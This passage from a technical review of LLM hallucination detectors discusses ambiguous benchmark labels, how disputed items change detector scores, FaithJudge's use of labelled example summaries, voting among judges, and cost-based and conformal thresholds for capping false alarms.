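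A third complaint is weaker. Turkey said that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a model changed this to "Syrian airspace". FaithBench's annotators all called this an unwanted hallucination. Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because of the word "its", but the natural reading is Turkey's airspace. The four examples show that FaithBench contains some errors, but they don't show how many.

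Stricter definitions don't prevent mistakes either. Ding and colleagues thank a reviewer for correcting dozens of annotation errors in VeriGray. Annotators using their categories must also separate knowledge of language, which counts as part of reading the document, from knowledge of the world, which counts as external to it. It is hard to say whether knowing that "H₂O" is "water" is knowledge of language or of the world, or whether "green jacket" is a golf term or a fact about golf.

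### Disputed and mislabelled items in older tests

Most tests have no label for unclear cases, so their annotators had to give those cases a definite label. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looks for the effects of these forced choices in 1,749 items from 14 such tests. Each item pairs a document with a statement that the document either supports or doesn't.

The researchers first asked four LLMs to judge every item and kept those on which at least one model contradicted the published label. Three further LLM checks then removed items where the model's reasoning was incomplete, illogical or unfaithful. Two of the researchers examined each of the remaining 344 items. Their initial agreement was only 52.4%, so they re-examined many of the disagreements. They concluded that 117 items had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and the model was wrong on the other 68. Mislabelled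 and ambiguous items therefore made up at least 16% of the collection.

The true share in the original tests could be higher or lower. Seo and colleagues had already removed many statements that no one could verify, such as those in which "this" referred to nothing. They also didn't check the roughly 1,400 items that their automatic steps had passed.

They sorted the ambiguous items by main cause:

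| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or indirect context | 38% | The statement uses a person's full name, but the document doesn't |
| Language with several meanings | 30% | A vague term allows two valid readings |
| Missing knowledge | 20% | The reader must know that H₂O is water |
| Numerical precision | 10% | The document has 1000.3 and the statement has 1000 |
| Other | 3% | |

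Strong models also disagreed more on these items. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85% of the clear items but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. The published results imply that o1 flagged about 14% of the ambiguous statements, while Claude and MiniCheck 7B each flagged 44%. With nine worked examples in its prompt, o1 flagged about 40%.

Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous items changed the ranking of detectors. The scores below are macro-averaged F1.

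| Detector | Original items | After cleaning | Ambiguous items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% (1st) | 86.0% (1st) | 26.7% |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4% (2nd) | 81.2% (5th) | 30.9% |
| o1 | 72.7% (3rd) | 85.4% (2nd) | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% (9th) | 67.2% (9th) | 13.5% |

The scores in the last column are far below the roughly 50% that random guessing would get on a balanced set. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the original tests labelled ambiguous items in different ways, but their own selection method is probably a larger cause. An item could enter the ambiguous set only if an LLM had contradicted its published label. Other LLMs tend to reach the same verdict as that LLM, so they also contradict the label and are marked wrong.

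The same selection may have helped the LLMs overtake MiniCheck, because removing items on which LLMs disagree with the labels is bound to raise LLMs' scores. Seo and colleagues left the four models used for selection out of the ranking, but the remaining LLMs may tend to make similar judgments. Nobody checked the items where only MiniCheck disagreed with a wrong label. People did confirm each correction, so the cleaned labels are probably better than the originals, but the new ranking still favors LLMs over MiniCheck.

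### Do detectors miss what people dispute?

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, measured human agreement and detector errors on the same summaries of financial text. They looked for three kinds of unsupported claim: sums of money such as "USD 1.3 billion", bare quantities such as "3.3 billion", and trend statements such as "revenue increased". Their detector used hand-written rules, not a language model. Two annotators independently labelled a sample, and the researchers compared the detector's results with the labels they agreed on.

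| Kind of claim | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of money | 0.883 | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Bare quantity | 0.657 | 53.4% | 96.2% |
| Trend | 0.451 | 54.3% | 88.0% |

People agreed least on trends, and the detector missed almost half of the unsupported ones. But it missed just as many unsupported bare quantities, on which people agreed much more. This counts against the explanation that the detector missed trends because they were unclear.

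The detector's rules explain some of the misses. When the source contained exact amounts, the detector could flag a trend only if it had also flagged an invented figure in the same summary, so it missed any invented trend that appeared without one. For bare quantities, 32 of the 34 misses came from summaries of sources without exact amounts, where people marked expressions such as "3.3 billion" that the rules didn't catch.

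The detector's rules raised false alarms on the same kind of material that people found hard. Eight of its nine false alarms on trends were faithful restatements of phrases such as "remained stable", and most of the annotators' disagreements about trends also involved restatements of this kind.

All these rates leave out the disputed cases. For trends, Li and Liu excluded 40 outputs on which the annotators disagreed and calculated the rates from the other 110. If those 40 were labeled and included, specificity could be anywhere from 57% to 92% and sensitivity from 25% to 79%, depending on their labels and on which of them the detector flagged.

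### Three ways to score disputed items

Researchers can drop disputed items, force each one into a category, or keep the spread of human labels. Tamber and colleagues published enough detail to compare the effects of these choices. Their judge, FaithJudge, is shown labelled summaries of the same article before it judges a summary. It flagged 27 of 203 consistent summaries, 34 of 84 benign, 38 of 67 questionable and 322 of 396 unwanted. The table shows how these verdicts score under different rules.

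| Treatment of disputed summaries | Specificity | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop benign and questionable | 86.7% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| Benign counts as correct, questionable as hallucinated | 78.7% | 77.8% | 78.3% |
| Both count as correct | 72.0% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| Both count as hallucinated | 86.7% | 72.0% | 79.4% |
| Each counts half as correct, half as hallucinated | 77.4% | 75.9% | 76.7% |

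The false positive rate is 13% in the first row and 28% in the third. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge how often the judge will flag summaries that a user finds acceptable.

Dropping disputed items gives the best balanced accuracy because it removes the cases on which the judge does worst. This is a reasonable way to test whether a detector can handle clear cases, but users will still encounter unclear ones, so the number of items dropped should be reported with the result.

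*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on 2,000 answers to questions that invite misconceptions. The researchers discarded 147 answers that the model first labeled hallucinated but then labeled factual on a second check. Among the remaining answers, the model flagged 83 of about 980 correct ones, or 8.5%. If all 147 discarded answers were correct, the first check alone would have flagged about 20% of correct answers. The 8.5% rate applies only to the labels the researchers kept, so a product that relies on a single check could have a much higher rate.

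Forcing a label on each borderline case keeps every item in the test and suits a product with a clear policy on benign additions. Without such a policy, the choice of label is arbitrary. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 56% when Bao and colleagues forced the labels and 62.5% when Tamber and colleagues dropped the disputed summaries. Small differences in the prompt and in how the two teams combined annotators' labels also contributed to the gap.

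Forcing a single label can also lead to the wrong choice of judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) examines the usual practice of reducing several human ratings to one "correct" label and picking the judge that matches it best. In the paper's experiments, the judge chosen by existing methods performed as much as 34% worse than the one chosen by methods that allow for disagreement.

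Keeping the spread means giving each output a share h, the proportion of annotators who call it hallucinated. With u equal to 1 if the detector leaves the output unflagged and 0 if it flags it,

specificity = Σ (1 − h)u / Σ (1 − h)

An output that splits annotators evenly counts as half a correct answer and half a hallucination. The last row of the table shows the result under the illustrative assumption that annotators split evenly on every benign and questionable summary.

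No yes-or-no detector can score 100% on both measures under this rule. A detector that flagged every unwanted summary and nothing else would have a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of 84%, because each disputed summary would count as half a missed hallucination. A judge that gives probabilities can do better if researchers compare them directly with h. If 30% of competent annotators would call an output hallucinated, the ideal probability is 0.3.

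Estimating h, the share of all competent annotators who would flag an output, takes more annotators than most tests have. If h is 30%, a panel of three will agree unanimously 37% of the time, usually to accept the output, so more than a third of such outputs will look undisputed.

Ding and colleagues tried a method that needs no estimate of h. They ranked their categories from contradicted to explicitly supported, with unclear sentences in the middle, and measured how often a detector put two sentences in the wrong order, counting ties as half an error. GPT-5 with web pages had the lowest loss, 31.9%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. But yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, so even a detector that perfectly separated supported sentences from all the others would have a loss of roughly 17%.

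A simpler remedy is to publish the share of outputs flagged under each label. FaithJudge flagged 13% of consistent summaries, 40% of benign ones, 57% of questionable ones and 81% of unwanted ones. With these figures and the number of summaries in each group, users can calculate specificity under whichever definition they prefer.

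## Can labelled examples bring a judge closer to human judgement?

Labelled examples can bring a capable LLM judge much closer to human annotators, at least when the examples concern the same document. On clear-cut summaries from FaithBench, OpenAI's o3-mini had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% with its best ordinary prompt and 84.0% when it also saw nine labelled summaries of the same article. The examples nearly doubled its sensitivity but somewhat reduced its specificity. Another judge did not improve overall, because the examples only made it flag more summaries.

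### How FaithJudge works

Tamber and colleagues built FaithJudge on FaithBench, which has ten labelled summaries of each article. To judge one summary, they put three things in the prompt:

1. the article
2. the other nine summaries of that article
3. the annotators' marks on those nine, which give the exact words in doubt, the related part of the article, and a label of benign, questionable or unwanted.

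The annotations can also include brief explanatory notes, according to the project's public code page, Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025). The judge then decides whether the tenth summary is consistent with the article. The researchers repeated this for all 750 summaries, each time leaving out the annotations on the summary being judged. The judge's weights don't change, so the examples affect it only through the prompt.

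One published verdict shows how strict a judge given labelled examples can be. An article about an explosion at a Chinese chemical plant calls the plant's product "reportedly carcinogenic", and a summary by the model Grok-3 dropped "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged the omission, which Tamber and colleagues consider small but critical. It also marked two other details as errors. The summary mentioned "no casualties" from an earlier explosion where the article says "no reports of casualties", and it described the plant as relocated from Xiamen when it had only been planned for that city. These two complaints are more debatable, and on the second, the article itself says that the government decided to "relocate the factory".

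### More catches and more false alarms

With nine examples, o3-mini has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%, based on the verdict counts given earlier. Tamber and colleagues didn't publish such counts for judges without examples, but balanced accuracy and macro-averaged F1 together determine both rates. The table gives the results for four judges. Except for o3-mini's rates with examples, the sensitivity and specificity figures are calculated from those two scores and could be off by a percentage point or two.

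| Judge | Sensitivity: no examples | Sensitivity: nine examples | Specificity: no examples | Specificity: nine examples | Balanced accuracy: no examples | Balanced accuracy: nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 44% | 81% | 94% | 87% | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 94% | 95% | 65% | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 86% | 92% | 69% | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 77% | 93% | 45% | 60.9% | 60.8% |

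With labelled examples, all four judges caught far more hallucinations but also flagged more of the consistent summaries. The two changes cancelled out for Llama 3.1 8B, but small models can still benefit. Qwen2.5 7B rose from 52.6% to 71.9%.

For o3-mini, a lower threshold explains only part of the gain. If the judge had been given no examples but had flagged more readily, until it flagged 13% of consistent summaries, it would have caught about 60% of the unwanted ones, according to the normal-distribution formula used earlier. With examples, it caught 81%. So roughly 16 points of the 37-point rise in sensitivity came from flagging more readily, and 21 came from telling the two kinds of summary apart better.

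With examples, GPT-4o learned to separate consistent from inconsistent summaries almost as well as o3-mini (d′ of about 1.9, compared with 2.0), but it became so ready to flag that it rejected a third of the consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy is lower mostly because of where its threshold ended up. Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *UDHRBench* with judges that check whether answers respect human rights. Examples shifted the judges' thresholds but didn't improve every judge, and the effect on misses and false alarms varied by judge.

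The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the examples, because the prompts also differ in wording. The figures without examples come from a prompt written for FACTS Grounding, a test from Google. With a second prompt that also had no examples, o3-mini scored 63.3%, so wording alone can change the result by five or six points. The gap between FaithJudge and the better of these two prompts is much larger, at 15 points.

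Whether catching more errors is worth the extra false alarms depends on how common hallucinations are. Two-thirds of the clear-cut FaithBench summaries are hallucinated. If only 5% were, about a quarter of o3-mini's flags would be right, with or without examples, because the examples roughly doubled both its sensitivity and its false positive rate. They would still help a user who wants to miss fewer errors.

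### From one example to nine

Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of examples while keeping the method the same. As they added examples, sensitivity rose notably, while specificity fell slightly but stayed high. They conclude that the judge flags more readily when it is given more of the mistakes that models make on a particular article. In this test, the gain in sensitivity came partly at the expense of specificity, but it was much larger than the loss.

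Their graph continues to ten examples, but the last point doesn't belong to the trend. Each article has only ten summaries, so the tenth example is the summary being judged, and the judge has the annotators' marks for it in its prompt. The result measures how closely the judge follows the annotations it reads. This is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show how well the judge finds errors in a new summary.

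The earlier examples may help because they point to the specific passages that models misread, so the judge can check those passages. Or they may help because they show how strict the annotators were in general, and that errors are common in this collection. Examples from other articles would provide only the second kind of information, so comparing the two sets of examples would show how much of the benefit depends on having labels for the same article.

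### Borderline summaries

The headline score of 84.0% leaves out the benign and questionable summaries, which together make up a fifth of the collection. FaithJudge flagged 40% of the benign summaries and 57% of the questionable ones.

We would expect a split near the middle for questionable summaries, since people disagree on them too. But the examples contain the label "benign", so the judge could in principle learn to recognize benign additions. Tamber and colleagues tested this by letting it choose between "consistent", "benign" and "unwanted". Of the 84 benign summaries, it labelled ten benign, 51 consistent and 23 unwanted.

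The third option worked more like a higher threshold. The judge called 294 of the 396 unwanted summaries unwanted (74%), down from 81% with two options. It also called 20 of the 203 consistent summaries unwanted (10%), down from 13%. Its d′ barely changed, from 2.0 to 1.9. The researchers kept the two-way version.

o3-mini still scored higher with examples than without when the disputed summaries were included. With all of them counted as hallucinated, it scored 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without on the 72 articles that Tamber and colleagues use to rank models. The gap was 12 points, compared with 15 when the disputed summaries were excluded.

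### Does a vote among judges do better?

Tamber and colleagues also combined judges, giving each one the same examples. A majority vote of Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%. Adding o3-mini as a fourth voter lowered it to 80.2%. Both votes were more accurate than GPT-4o, the best of the first three judges alone at 79.5%, but less accurate than o3-mini alone at 84.0%.

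The voting rule explains why adding o3-mini, the best judge, didn't help. Two flags were enough to reject a summary when there were three judges, and they were still enough with four because the researchers counted a tie as a hallucination. The fourth judge could therefore add rejections but never prevent one. The published scores imply that sensitivity rose from about 90% to 92% and specificity fell from about 72% to 69%. The first three judges already flagged too many consistent summaries, and o3-mini couldn't correct this even though it flagged fewer of them.

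A different panel did better. The majority vote of o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick beat the best single judge on three of four test sets.

| Test set | Best single judge | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, disputed cases counted as hallucinated | 77.6% | 79.1% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 84.9% | 88.0% |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 85.4% | 83.8% |
| RAGTruth, descriptions written from data | 85.1% | 85.8% |

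These gains are small compared with what independent judges would achieve. If three judges were each right 77% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right about 87% of the time. On FaithBench, the three judges scored between 75.5% and 77.6%, and their majority vote reached only 79.1%, so they evidently make many of the same mistakes. Tamber and colleagues decided to use one judge because running three costs more.

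Judges given labelled examples also still differ widely in how readily they flag responses. Tamber and colleagues gave the same three models labelled examples and had them judge 511 responses written by o3-mini. Gemini flagged 29 (6%), o3-mini 64 (13%) and Llama 94 (18%), so the reported hallucination rate for the same text depended heavily on the judge. None of the judges ranked its own responses first. Gemini ranked o3-mini first, and o3-mini and Llama both ranked Gemini first.

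### Labels for every article

FaithJudge needs several labelled summaries of each article it works on. A company that summarizes new documents every day can't use it, because labelling several summaries of each document would take people longer than checking the one the company needs. The method suits a fixed test, where people label the older summaries once and the judge can then assess any number of new models on the same articles. By July 2025, Vectara had used it this way to rank 46 models.

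FaithJudge's ranking was closer to human judgement than an earlier one by HHEM, the entailment checker mentioned in the first section. The ten models in FaithBench form 45 pairs. When every kind of hallucination was counted, FaithJudge ordered six of these pairs differently from the annotators, while HHEM ordered 16 differently.

For the best models, though, false alarms could account for much of the reported rate. FaithJudge flagged 14 of 72 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash, or 19%. Correcting for the judge's error rates on the clear FaithBench cases gives a true rate of about 9%, which would mean that eight or nine of the 14 flags were wrong. This estimate is rough because it ignores borderline summaries and assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for a newer model. The labelled mistakes come from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they may help the judge less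 if newer models make different mistakes.

The cost of labelling also limits the size of the test. Vectara uses a commercial version of HHEM to score its larger public ranking, which covers more than 7,700 articles. Nine labelled summaries for each article would require labelling about 69,000 summaries.

Vectara sells that detector, and nine of the ten researchers behind FaithJudge did the work while at the company. However, the results don't favour its product, since the open version of HHEM did little better than chance on FaithBench and FaithJudge runs on a model from OpenAI. It matters more that some of the same researchers also built FaithBench, so the method and the labels used to test it come partly from the same people. The results on RAGTruth, which a different team labelled, are therefore reassuring. Examples raised balanced accuracy there from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries, from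 81.6% to 85.4% on answers to questions, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on business descriptions written from data. Tamber and colleagues had removed every source for which no model hallucinated, so these figures don't cover the easiest material.

A judge can also agree more with the annotators by copying their mistakes. If annotators misread a passage and marked the same acceptable phrase as an error in several summaries, a judge that copied them would score higher. Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench. *PrivacyAlign*, a 2026 project on whether AI agents reveal private information, also shows its judge human annotations for the same task, with instructions in the prompt to treat them as guidance rather than ground truth because annotators can disagree or overlook things.

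### Other uses for the same labels

Labels can improve a judge's instructions without appearing in the prompt, so not every document needs them. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used human faithfulness labels on 540 model outputs to revise a judge's prompt until its verdicts matched the labels more closely. The study then checked the final prompt on 108 other outputs and tried it with several newer models. Claude Opus 5 agreed best with the human labels on both sets, but it was too expensive for the full study, which used Kimi K3 instead.

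Studying the disagreements can show what an instruction lacks. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) used a judge to decide when an AI facilitator should speak in a group discussion. With the first instructions, the judge's kappa with human annotators was 0.29. The researchers noticed that people first considered the state of the conversation. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, kappa rose to 0.70 on 50 decision points. Checking the instructions on separate examples matters because instructions revised to fit 50 cases tend to fit those cases better than new ones. Valjakka and colleagues found a similarly large effect without any examples when they changed the definition from unsupported claims to false ones.

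With thousands of labels, developers can train part of the judge. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) placed 32 extra lists in front of the prompt and adjusted only those, leaving the model itself unchanged. They used 9,615 shop-chatbot responses that people had rated for bias, toxicity or personalization. Agreement with people improved for all four models on all three qualities. For the smallest model, Krippendorff's alpha on bias rose from −0.76, far worse than chance, to 0.75.

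Fuller instructions sometimes achieved as much as training. When Janusko and colleagues gave a larger model, Qwen 3.5 9B, the full guidelines written for the human annotators instead of a short summary, its alpha on toxicity rose from −0.40 to 0.76 with no training. The full guidelines had mixed effects on the other two qualities. None of these tests concerned hallucinations, so they show that labels and guidelines can change a judge's standard, but not how many false alarms a hallucination judge would avoid.

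Human guidance may help most on specialized material. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, ordinary GPT judges caught 9% of hallucinations in mental health chatbots' answers and had an F1 of 0.17, while a detector that drew on human expertise had an F1 of 0.72.

On simpler claims, newer judges can do well without examples. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with human labels on claims made by AI search tools. One annotator found 46 unsupported claims and 55 supported ones. Gemini 3 Flash caught all 46 and GPT-5.2 caught 45, with three to five false alarms. But on another set of claims, labelled by a second annotator, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator had accepted. The researchers think the model applied a strict rule against overstatement to borderline claims. Examples from the second annotator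 might have prevented those flags, but they would have taught the judge that person's standard, which other readers may not share.

When a person and a judge disagree, sometimes the person's label is the one that should change. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), the author labelled 30 parts of model responses and compared the labels with those of two Claude models, which matched on 20 and 22. After rereading the ten disagreements with the weaker judge, the author decided that the judge had been right in five and had missed strengthened claims in three, and that the other two were borderline.

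## How should the threshold be set, and can false alarms be capped?

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a hallucination is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, a detector should flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being hallucinated. A detector's owner who can't put a number on that ratio can instead cap the false positive rate, at 5% for example, by comparing each new answer with a set of known-correct ones. The cap holds only while new answers resemble that set, and it doesn't guarantee that the detector catches any hallucinations.

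### Weighing the two costs

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being hallucinated, by whichever definition the owner uses. A false alarm costs C_F and a missed hallucination costs C_M. The expected costs are then

flagging: (1 − p) × C_F

not flagging: p × C_M

Flagging is cheaper when p × C_M is greater than (1 − p) × C_F, which means when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, it should be 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. Anyone who keeps a default threshold of 50% is treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

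*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) gives the same formula for deciding which computer security alerts to investigate. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970 and argues that a system's owner must be able to change the threshold as the stakes rise.

The relative weights given to misses and false alarms can also reverse the ranking of detectors that look equally good. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability for each, with the general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol. The test used 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, of which 943 had content that the source contradicted or didn't support. Three judges had balanced accuracies between 82.5% and 82.7%. The counts below come from the paper's published error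 rates, and each false alarm has a weight of 1.

| Judge | Missed hallucinations | False alarms | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 297 | 55 | 352 | 2,728 |
| jev | 194 | 249 | 443 | 1,995 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 56 | 499 | 555 | 1,003 |

Perplexity Decider is the best choice if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and GPT-6 Sol is the best if a miss is nine times as bad. They break even when a miss is about 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. That break-even point depends on how common hallucinations are, and 35% of these responses were hallucinated. If only 5% were, GPT-6 Sol would raise far more false alarms for each extra hallucination it caught, and a miss would have to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm to justify them.

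### Why the score must be a calibrated probability

The cost rule works only if the detector's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of answers scored 0.1 are hallucinated, about 20% of those scored 0.2, and so on. Many detectors are not calibrated. Cherif found that answers self-consistency scored between 0.05 and 0.20 were hallucinated 39% to 69% of the time. A threshold of 0.5 would have flagged none of them.

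A detector can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Self-consistency had the second-highest AUROC of Cherif's six methods, while the best-calibrated method had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance. A detector that gives every answer a score equal to the prevalence is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct answers from hallucinations.

All the judges that Liu and colleagues tested were overconfident, the GPT-6 models most of all. When such a judge gives an answer a 5% chance of being hallucinated, the real chance might be 15%. With a threshold of 10%, the judge would wrongly fail to flag that answer.

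The usual remedy is to label a sample of answers and replace each score with the hallucination rate observed among answers with similar scores. The sample must have the same prevalence as the answers the detector will check, or the owner must adjust for the difference:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose an answer with a certain score has a 50% chance of being hallucinated in a test set where 35% of answers are hallucinated. In a product where only 5% are, an answer with the same score has about a 9% chance, provided that the distributions of scores for hallucinations and for correct answers are both unchanged. If the detector's threshold is a 10% chance of hallucination, it should flag an answer with that score in the test but not in the product.

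### Capping the false positive rate

Calibrated probabilities don't limit the false positive rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 99% of outputs each have a 99.5% chance of being wrong and the other 1% each have a 50% chance. If a detector flags only outputs that are at least 99% likely to be wrong, nearly every flag is right, but the false positive rate is about 50% because about half of the few correct outputs are in the first group.

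To control the false alarm rate directly, the owner can collect correct answers, score them, and set the threshold so that only 5% exceed it. Sensitivity is then whatever the detector achieves at that threshold. This suits an owner who knows how many false alarms users will tolerate but can't estimate the harm of a missed error.

A threshold fitted to a small sample may let through more false alarms than intended, and conformal methods allow for this. Take n answers known to be correct, called the calibration set, and compare a new answer's suspicion score with theirs. The conformal p-value is

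p-value = (1 + number of calibration answers that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the new answer if its p-value is no greater than the cap. With 99 calibration answers, the p-value is (1 + k) / 100, where k is the number of calibration answers that score at least as high as the new one. With a cap of 5%, the detector therefore flags the new answer only if k is at most four.

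If the new answer is correct and comes from the same source as the 99 calibration answers, it is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places when all the answers are ranked by score. The detector flags it only if it is in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%, and ties can only lower that figure. This holds for any score distribution and any detector, as long as the new answer and the calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

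A p-value of 3% means that the answer's score is unusually high for a correct answer, not that the answer has a 3% chance of being correct. With n correct answers to compare against, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1), so a cap of 5% needs at least 19 correct answers and a cap of 1% needs at least 99. With fewer, the detector can't flag anything.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have drawn. With 99 answers, there is a 44% chance that the threshold's true false positive rate is above 5%, and about a one-in-20 chance that it is above 9%. An owner who wants to be 95% sure of staying below 5% can flag an answer only if at most one of the 99 scores at least as high. This lowers the average false positive rate to 2%, but it also lowers sensitivity, from 44% to 29% for the weaker detector in the earlier worked example, with means 1.5 standard deviations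 apart.

### What a strict cap costs with coarse scores

Chegini and colleagues suspected that a judge's stated confidence works badly at strict thresholds because the judge uses only a few distinct numbers. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how much this hurts performance on a different task, separating phishing and spam from legitimate email. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, aimed for a false positive rate of 1%, and compared the conformal threshold with an ordinary one chosen on validation data.

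| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: sensitivity | Ordinary threshold: false positive rate | Conformal: sensitivity | Conformal: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | 1,176 | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

Only a few thresholds were possible for GPT-4o. One gave a false positive rate of 1.5%, just over the cap, and the next gave 0.1% but reduced correct detections by a third. When the researchers let GPT-4o's answers vary and averaged three scores for each email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105. Sensitivity under the cap was then 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

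The ordinary threshold for Claude produced four times the intended rate of false alarms. This is unlikely to be chance, because the validation set contained about 1,700 legitimate emails. More likely, many emails scored exactly at the threshold and the ordinary method flagged them all. The conformal p-value avoids this by counting ties against flagging, but an owner who checked the validation results carefully could probably have avoided it too.

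### Combining several scores under one cap

Because the best detector varies between models and subjects, a system's owner may want to use several at once. But flagging every answer that any detector flags would push the overall false positive rate above the cap. If seven independent detectors each had a false positive rate of 10%, together they would flag about 52% of correct answers.

The multiple-testing method of Li and colleagues avoids this by requiring stronger evidence when fewer scores agree. It calculates a conformal p-value for each of K scores, sorts them from smallest to largest, and flags if, for any position j in that order,

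j-th smallest p-value ≤ [α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))] × j/K

Here α is the cap and ε is a safety margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With seven scores, a cap of 10% and no margin, the method flags an answer if one p-value is at most 0.55%, if two are at most 1.1%, and so on, up to all seven being at most 3.9%. The sum in the denominator makes the limits strict enough to hold however closely the scores are related, which matters because most of these scores measure disagreement among the same sampled answers.

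The method assumes that the model answers the calibration questions correctly and that these questions come from the same distribution as those it will answer correctly later. If the calibration set is large enough, the false positive rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets. The required size depends on α, ε, δ and K, but not on the model or the subject.

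Li and colleagues tested the method by drawing 20 answers to each question. On TriviaQA and CoQA, they counted a question as correctly answered if at least 18 of the 20 passed a ROUGE-L word-overlap check. The minimum was 16 on HaluEval and 14 on school mathematics. The method therefore flags questions that tend to produce hallucinations, rather than flagging individual answers. The table gives sensitivity at a false positive rate of 10%, with ranges covering four models.

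| Questions | Combined method | Best single score | Worst single score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 86–90% | 85–89% | 0–60% |
| CoQA, about a supplied passage | 74–76% | 72–75% | 37–42% |
| HaluEval | 72–77% | 69–72% | 36–41% |
| CoQA, Qwen3-4B | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| School mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 64% | 1% |
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18% | 33% | 0.2% |

Combining scores protects an owner who doesn't know which one will work. Word overlap between the sampled answers caught no errors on TriviaQA for one model but was the best single score on mathematics. Combining works less well when most of the scores fail together, as they did on long solutions that reach the same answer by different routes, because the weak scores dilute the useful one.

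These sensitivities are probably higher than a user would get if the guarantee held. In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues say they adjusted the limits by experiment until the false positive rate met the 10% target. They also say that 1,000 calibration questions were too few for a strong guarantee. Under their condition for the guarantee, 1,000 questions can't give even 90% confidence in a 10% cap with seven scores, whatever ε is. A larger ε allows a smaller calibration set but makes the limits stricter, which lowers sensitivity.

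### A floor on sensitivity

The same counting argument can limit missed hallucinations instead. The owner collects answers known to be hallucinated and sets the threshold low enough to catch most of them. With 99 such answers and a target sensitivity of 90%, the detector leaves a new answer unflagged only if at most nine of the 99 score as low or lower.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, tried this with Llama-3-8B on trivia and mathematics questions. They calibrated on an even mix of the two, then tested on 100 different mixes. Average sensitivity was roughly on target, but it varied widely from mix to mix because a single threshold suits one subject better than the other. They then set a separate threshold for each new question, giving more weight to calibration answers whose questions resemble it. This kept sensitivity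 much closer to the target. They prove that two related methods work when the calibration data include subject labels, but the version for hallucinations doesn't use such labels and is supported only by experiments.

Setting a minimum sensitivity does not limit false alarms. The two detectors in the earlier worked example show how much specificity can be lost by setting that minimum, and how much sensitivity can be lost by capping false alarms instead.

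| Detector | Sensitivity if the false positive rate is 5% | False positive rate if sensitivity is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Means 1.5 standard deviations apart | 44% | 41% |
| Means 2.5 standard deviations apart | 80% | 11% |

Meeting both targets at once would require means about 2.9 standard deviations apart. No choice of threshold can replace that separation.

### Watching an agent while it works

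Stopping an AI agent's failing run early saves time and money, but checking after every step creates many chances for a false alarm. If ten independent checks each wrongly flagged 5% of successful runs, together they would flag about 40% of them.

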